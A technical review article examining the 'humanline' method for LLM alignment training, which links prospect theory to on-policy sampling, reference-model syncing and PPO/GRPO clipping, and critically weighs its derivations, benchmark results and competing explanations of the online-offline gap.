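The decision weights of the two extreme outcomes are higher than their probabilities, and the weight of the typical outcome is much lower. The gamble pays 30 dollars on average. Under the median value function, its subjective value is +4.4 with the true probabilities, so a person would accept it, but −7.4 with the decision weights, so the same person would reject it.

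### Why on-policy sampling might match perception

In online training, the policy generates new answers as it learns, and a reward model or answer checker scores them. These answers are on-policy, meaning they come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, often from another model.

Liu and colleagues treat an answer's implied reward as the outcome of a gamble and ask which answers a developer should train on to maximise human utility. They prove that if $\omega$ is the perceived distribution of outcomes, $Q$ is the distribution in the training data and the value function $v$ never exceeds $\|v\|_\infty$ in size, then

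$$|u_\omega - u_Q| \le \|v\|_\infty \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

where $u_\omega$ and $u_Q$ are the expected values under the two distributions. Training data that resemble what people perceive therefore give a good estimate of human utility.

The proof requires a bounded value function. KTO's logistic function is bounded, but prospect theory's power function for human value and DPO's log-sigmoid are not. The proof also requires the decision weights to form a probability distribution, but the weights in the gamble add up to only 0.86.

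More importantly, the inequality does not show that on-policy data are closer to human perception than offline data. Liu and colleagues support that claim with a sketch of the distributions and an assumption that people start from the current policy's probabilities and distort them. Answers from a weaker model tend to have lower implied rewards than the policy's own answers, and answers from a stronger model have higher ones, so both should be further from what people perceive.

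On this assumption, on-policy data would match perception perfectly if $\gamma$ were 1, so the supposed advantage of on-policy sampling is greatest for people with no bias. Including the bias leads to a different prediction, that on-policy data should be good but not ideal and that correcting them for human perception should improve them further.

### From perceived probabilities to clipping

Liu and colleagues also argue that standard reinforcement-learning methods already contain a perceptual bias. Their main example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simpler variant of PPO that scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Like PPO, it clips $q$, the policy's probability for a token divided by the reference model's.

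Their argument starts from rejection sampling, a way to imitate one distribution using samples from another by discarding some of them. They propose to reject a token when

$$q < M B, \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\gamma, 1)$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on $q$ and $B$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The derivation assumes that:

- the answers come from the current reference model;
- people distort the probabilities of text as they distort those of monetary outcomes;
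- for any given answer, the total probability of more extreme answers is negligible.

With these assumptions, the weight on a long answer of probability $p$ is about $p^\gamma$, which splits into a product over tokens.

The last assumption can't hold for a typical answer, since many other answers are more extreme. The assumption removes the underweighting of typical outcomes, because $p^\gamma$ is larger than $p$ for every answer when $\gamma$ is below 1. With a million equally likely answers and $\gamma = 0.61$, the weights would add up to about 219. In this example, rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives back the original probabilities.

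There also seems to be a gap in the derivation. The probability of accepting a token under the proposed rule is $(q/M)^\gamma$, so if the tokens come from the reference model, the accepted ones follow

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\gamma} = \pi_\theta^{\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\gamma}$$

up to a constant. This is a blend of the two models, not $\pi_\theta^\gamma$. When the policy and the reference model are identical, the rule accepts every token equally often and leaves the policy's probabilities undistorted, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The derivation would work only if the reference model's samples had already been distorted in the same way.

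To get from this rule to clipping, Liu and colleagues add a mirror-image rule for tokens with a high $q$ and allow both parameters of each Beta distribution to vary. For the lower limit $\epsilon_P$, they set the parameters to $c\,\epsilon_P/M$ and $c\,(1-\epsilon_P/M)$ and let $c$ go to infinity. The random threshold then settles at exactly $\epsilon_P$. With the matching upper limit $\epsilon_R$, training keeps a token only if

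$$\epsilon_P \le q \le \epsilon_R$$

This is the clipped part of PPO and GRPO, so clipping is a limiting case of the sampling method. But the limit discards the human parameter. With $\gamma = 0.61$, $B$ has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30, whereas in the limit $B$ is a constant that the developer can set to any value. The theorem shows only that a flexible family of rejection rules includes clipping, not that clipping reflects how people see probabilities.

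Clipping also appears to weight outcomes in the wrong direction. People overweight extreme outcomes, but if the outcome is the log-ratio, as it is here, clipping removes the gradient from the tokens with the most extreme outcomes. PPO and GRPO remove it less completely because their loss also has an unclipped term, which still lets a good token recover if its probability has fallen too far.

### Two changes to training

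Liu and colleagues turn the theory into two changes that work with DPO, KTO, GRPO and other losses that have a reference model. They call the modified losses humanline variants.

Humanline syncing copies the policy's weights into the reference model every $k$ steps, after the loss is calculated but before the policy is updated. With $k = 1$, the reference model is therefore always one update behind the policy.

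Humanline clipping limits each token's $q$ before it enters the loss. The default range for $\log q$ is −1.5 to 1.5, so a token gets no gradient if its probability is less than 0.22 times or more than 4.48 times the reference model's. GRPO then applies its own clipping.

Syncing changes the meaning of KTO's other components. With $k = 1$, an answer's implied reward measures only how much the previous update changed its probability, instead of how far training has moved it overall. If that change is 2 nats, then with the $\beta$ of 0.25 used in these experiments and $z_0$ at zero, the answer gets 94% of the maximum weight. The value function is almost straight over this range, so the exact reference point hardly matters. Frequent syncing probably removes most of the saturation that was useful in the KTO ablations.

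### Results on instruction following

The main experiment used Llama3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback ArmoRM, a set of preference pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. For online training, the policy generated eight answers to each prompt, in rounds of 1,024 prompts, and ArmoRM selected the best and worst. Offline and online training used about the same amount of data. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

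| Loss | Win rate | Offline | Offline + humanline | Online | Online + humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Length-controlled | 17.40 | 22.19 | 22.45 | 22.79 |
| DPO | Length-controlled | 18.07 | 24.82 | 24.96 | 26.84 |
| GRPO | Length-controlled | 15.52 | 25.24 | 25.05 | 26.10 |
| KTO | Raw | 14.13 | 14.70 | 19.47 | 18.78 |
| DPO | Raw | 16.07 | 20.18 | 22.99 | 23.64 |
| GRPO | Raw | 12.61 | 18.11 | 18.82 | 21.57 |

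On the length-controlled measure, online training was 1.3 to 1.6 times as good as offline training, and the humanline variants closed the gap for all three losses. Offline humanline GRPO was also more than six times faster than online GRPO. Each score has a standard error of about 1.35 points, so the improvements over offline training are 2.5 to 5 standard errors if the scores are independent. By the same calculation, humanline and online training could still differ by 3 or 4 points.

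The results are weaker in raw win rates, where humanline training closed about 89% of the gap for GRPO and 59% for DPO, but only 11% for KTO. The length correction compensates for the humanline KTO model's shorter answers, which averaged 1,407 characters against 1,744 for the online model. The KTO result also depends on the data. With answers written by Gemma2-9B-Instruct, offline humanline KTO reached a raw win rate of 20.30, slightly above online KTO.

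The larger Gemma2-27B-Instruct, trained with humanline DPO on the Gemma2-9B answers, had a length-controlled win rate of 67.45, compared with 66.49 for online DPO. Its raw win rate was 61.37, far below the online model's 74.22. Humanline DPO therefore closed the gap with online DPO only after the correction for length.

The last column of the table shows results for prospect theory's distinctive prediction that imitating human perception during training should further improve performance with on-policy data. The gains were 0.3, 1.9 and 1.1 points on the length-controlled measure, all within sampling error, and KTO's raw win rate fell. Liu and colleagues expected only a small benefit because on-policy data are already close to what people perceive, but the results are equally consistent with no benefit.

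### Other explanations of the online-offline gap

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) had already tried moving the reference model with DPO, IPO and KTO on offline data, in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They either blended the policy's weights into the reference model at every step or replaced the reference model at fixed intervals. On Arena-Hard with Llama3, the best versions gained 9.5 points for DPO, 15.1 for IPO and 2.3 for KTO.

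Their explanation comes from optimisation. In DPO, part of the loss's curvature depends on the factor

$$\sigma(s)\big(1-\sigma(s)\big), \qquad s = \beta\big(r_\theta(x,y_l) - r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

Training drives $s$ down from zero, so this factor shrinks from 0.25 towards zero. If the probabilities of both answers have started to fall, as they often do, the trend may then be hard to reverse, and the lost probability can go to poor answers that are not in the data. Replacing the reference model with the policy sets $s$ back to zero and restores the curvature. Gorbatovski and colleagues compare this to trust-region methods, which optimise within a limited distance of a point and then move the point. The evidence for their explanation is weaker for KTO, which showed no such problem in their toy experiment.

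*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to data coverage, or how well the sampled answers represent those the ideal policy would give. A better policy produces more informative answers, and training on them improves the policy again. In the paper's simplified model, an offline learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ measures how poor the initial coverage is. On-policy DPO needs only about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factors multiplying $C$ are 10,000 and 4.6. The proof assumes large enough batches, accurate feedback and a simple class of policies, and it does not rely on any misperception of probabilities.

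The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues that feedback on the policy's own answers can expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons miss.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhou and Cai attributed part of the gap to the separate preference model that labels new answers in online training. They trained such a model from the same data and starting checkpoint as the policy, then used its predicted probabilities as softer labels for the fixed dataset. With Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH, the average win rate was 63.3% for offline DPO and 72.7% for three rounds of iterative DPO. The softer labels raised the offline win rate to 68.0%, which closed half the gap without any new answers.

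Online training also depends heavily on the quality of those labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the original labels, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO. But label quality cannot explain the gap in the Humanline experiment, because ArmoRM labelled both the offline and online answers.

### What the ablations separate

Syncing the reference model produced most of the humanline improvement. Without syncing, performance was as bad as with ordinary offline training. Syncing without clipping gave a large gain but still fell short of online training. Both results appear only in a chart. In the GRPO runs, syncing every four steps worked as well as syncing every step, but performance declined steadily with less frequent syncing.

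Probability weighting doesn't predict the benefit of syncing the reference model. Liu and colleagues justify syncing by saying that the standard for judging a policy changes as the policy improves. This argument concerns the reference point, which belongs to the value function, and it doesn't explain why the standard should move every step or every four steps. The trust-region account does predict that moving the reference model will help on fixed data.

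Liu and colleagues point out that trust-region syncing did much worse than humanline syncing in their test. Trust-region syncing copies the policy into the reference model after an update, so the two models start the next step identical, whereas humanline syncing leaves the reference model one update behind. But they compared humanline syncing at every step with trust-region syncing every 1,024 steps, the best interval in their search. One pass through their 10,000 pairs takes only about 313 steps, so the interval may refer to 1,024 examples, which is 32 steps. Either way, the two methods differed in both the timing and the frequency of syncing. Running both at every step ($k = 1$) would show whether the one-update delay matters.

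The clipping results give no special support to the human-perception explanation either. Liu and colleagues chose the range of ±1.5 because it worked best. Changing the limits moved humanline DPO's length-controlled win rate only between 22.6 and 24.8, little more than sampling error. Fixed clipping also performed at least as well as the random Beta thresholds, which are closer to the theory, and was more stable. They report no run with $\gamma$ set to an estimate from human subjects, and they leave open whether it should vary from person to person. Varying $\gamma$ to see whether the best value lies near 0.61 would test the weighting function most directly, but this has not been done.

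The source of the data mattered about as much as the humanline changes. For Gemma2-27B-Instruct, switching ordinary offline DPO from Llama3-8B answers to Gemma2-9B answers raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.6 to 56.6. Keeping the Llama answers and adding the humanline changes instead raised it from 48.6 to 56.3, about 10 points below online training.

Liu and colleagues found that the reference model's average log-probability per token, measured before training, was a good indicator of data quality. In the worst quarter of the data, this average ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, or typical token probabilities of 36% to 70%. Models trained on that quarter did significantly worse than models trained on the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping discards more tokens from unlikely answers. The coverage account also predicts that answers close to the model's own will be more useful.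 Prospect theory could fit this result through the assumption that perceived probabilities follow the policy's, but that explanation does not involve the overweighting of rare outcomes.

In the main Llama experiment, another copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote the offline answers, so they were on-policy at the start and became outdated only as the policy changed. This should make the gap unusually easy to close, although the humanline variants also worked well when Llama was trained on the Gemma2-9B answers.

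Syncing helped even when the dataset stayed the same, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. Plausibly, suitable data provide useful examples and syncing lets the policy keep learning from them after a fixed reference model would have caused saturation or clipping. GRPO's settings support this. With a fixed reference model, its clipping limit had to be 0.50 instead of 0.15, presumably because a tighter limit would have clipped too many tokens as the policy moved away from the reference model.

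### Mathematics without human judges

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. Ordinary online GRPO sampled new answers at every step. When they instead sampled 64 times as many answers every 64 steps, the model did significantly worse. Humanline GRPO on the same schedule caught up with the online model within 1,000 training steps, and after 1,600 steps both scored $0.593 \pm 0.019$ on the MATH500 test.

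This is useful evidence that syncing can make up for infrequent sampling, but it fits poorly with a theory of human utility. A program checks the answers, so nobody's perception of probability affects the reward. Liu and colleagues concede that human utility seems irrelevant to mathematical correctness. They suggest that perceptual biases may still help because the model reasons in language, which is a human abstraction. This argument would apply to almost any language-model task and doesn't predict how much a bias should help.

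GRPO's clipping offers a simpler explanation. If the reference model stays fixed while the policy trains on stored answers for 64 steps, more and more tokens leave the clipping range and stop contributing to the gradient. Syncing the reference model with the policy brings their probability ratios back towards 1, so those tokens contribute again. The best interval also differed from the one for instruction following. Here, syncing at every step ($k = 1$) made the reward collapse, while intervals of 12 to 24 steps worked, or about three to five syncs per batch. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to instability in the smaller model, which concerns training rather than how quickly people's expectations change.

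### Use and replication

Liu and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. There appears to be no independent replication as of October 2026.

Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, an article from Ethayarajh's university, reports his view that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a combination of online and humanline training. The model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a similar rule. GLM-5 learned from answers written by slightly older versions of itself, and training excluded any token whose probability ratio fell outside a range around 1.

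However, GLM-5's ratio compares the policy with the model that wrote the answer, not with a reference model synced by the humanline method. The developers say they used the rule to keep training stable and to avoid storing many old versions of the model, and that they accepted some bias from outdated answers in return. GLM-5 shows that two-sided clipping is practical at scale, but its developers used it for engineering reasons and reported no test of human perception. Chicago Booth itself describes prospect theory as only one possible explanation for the humanline results.
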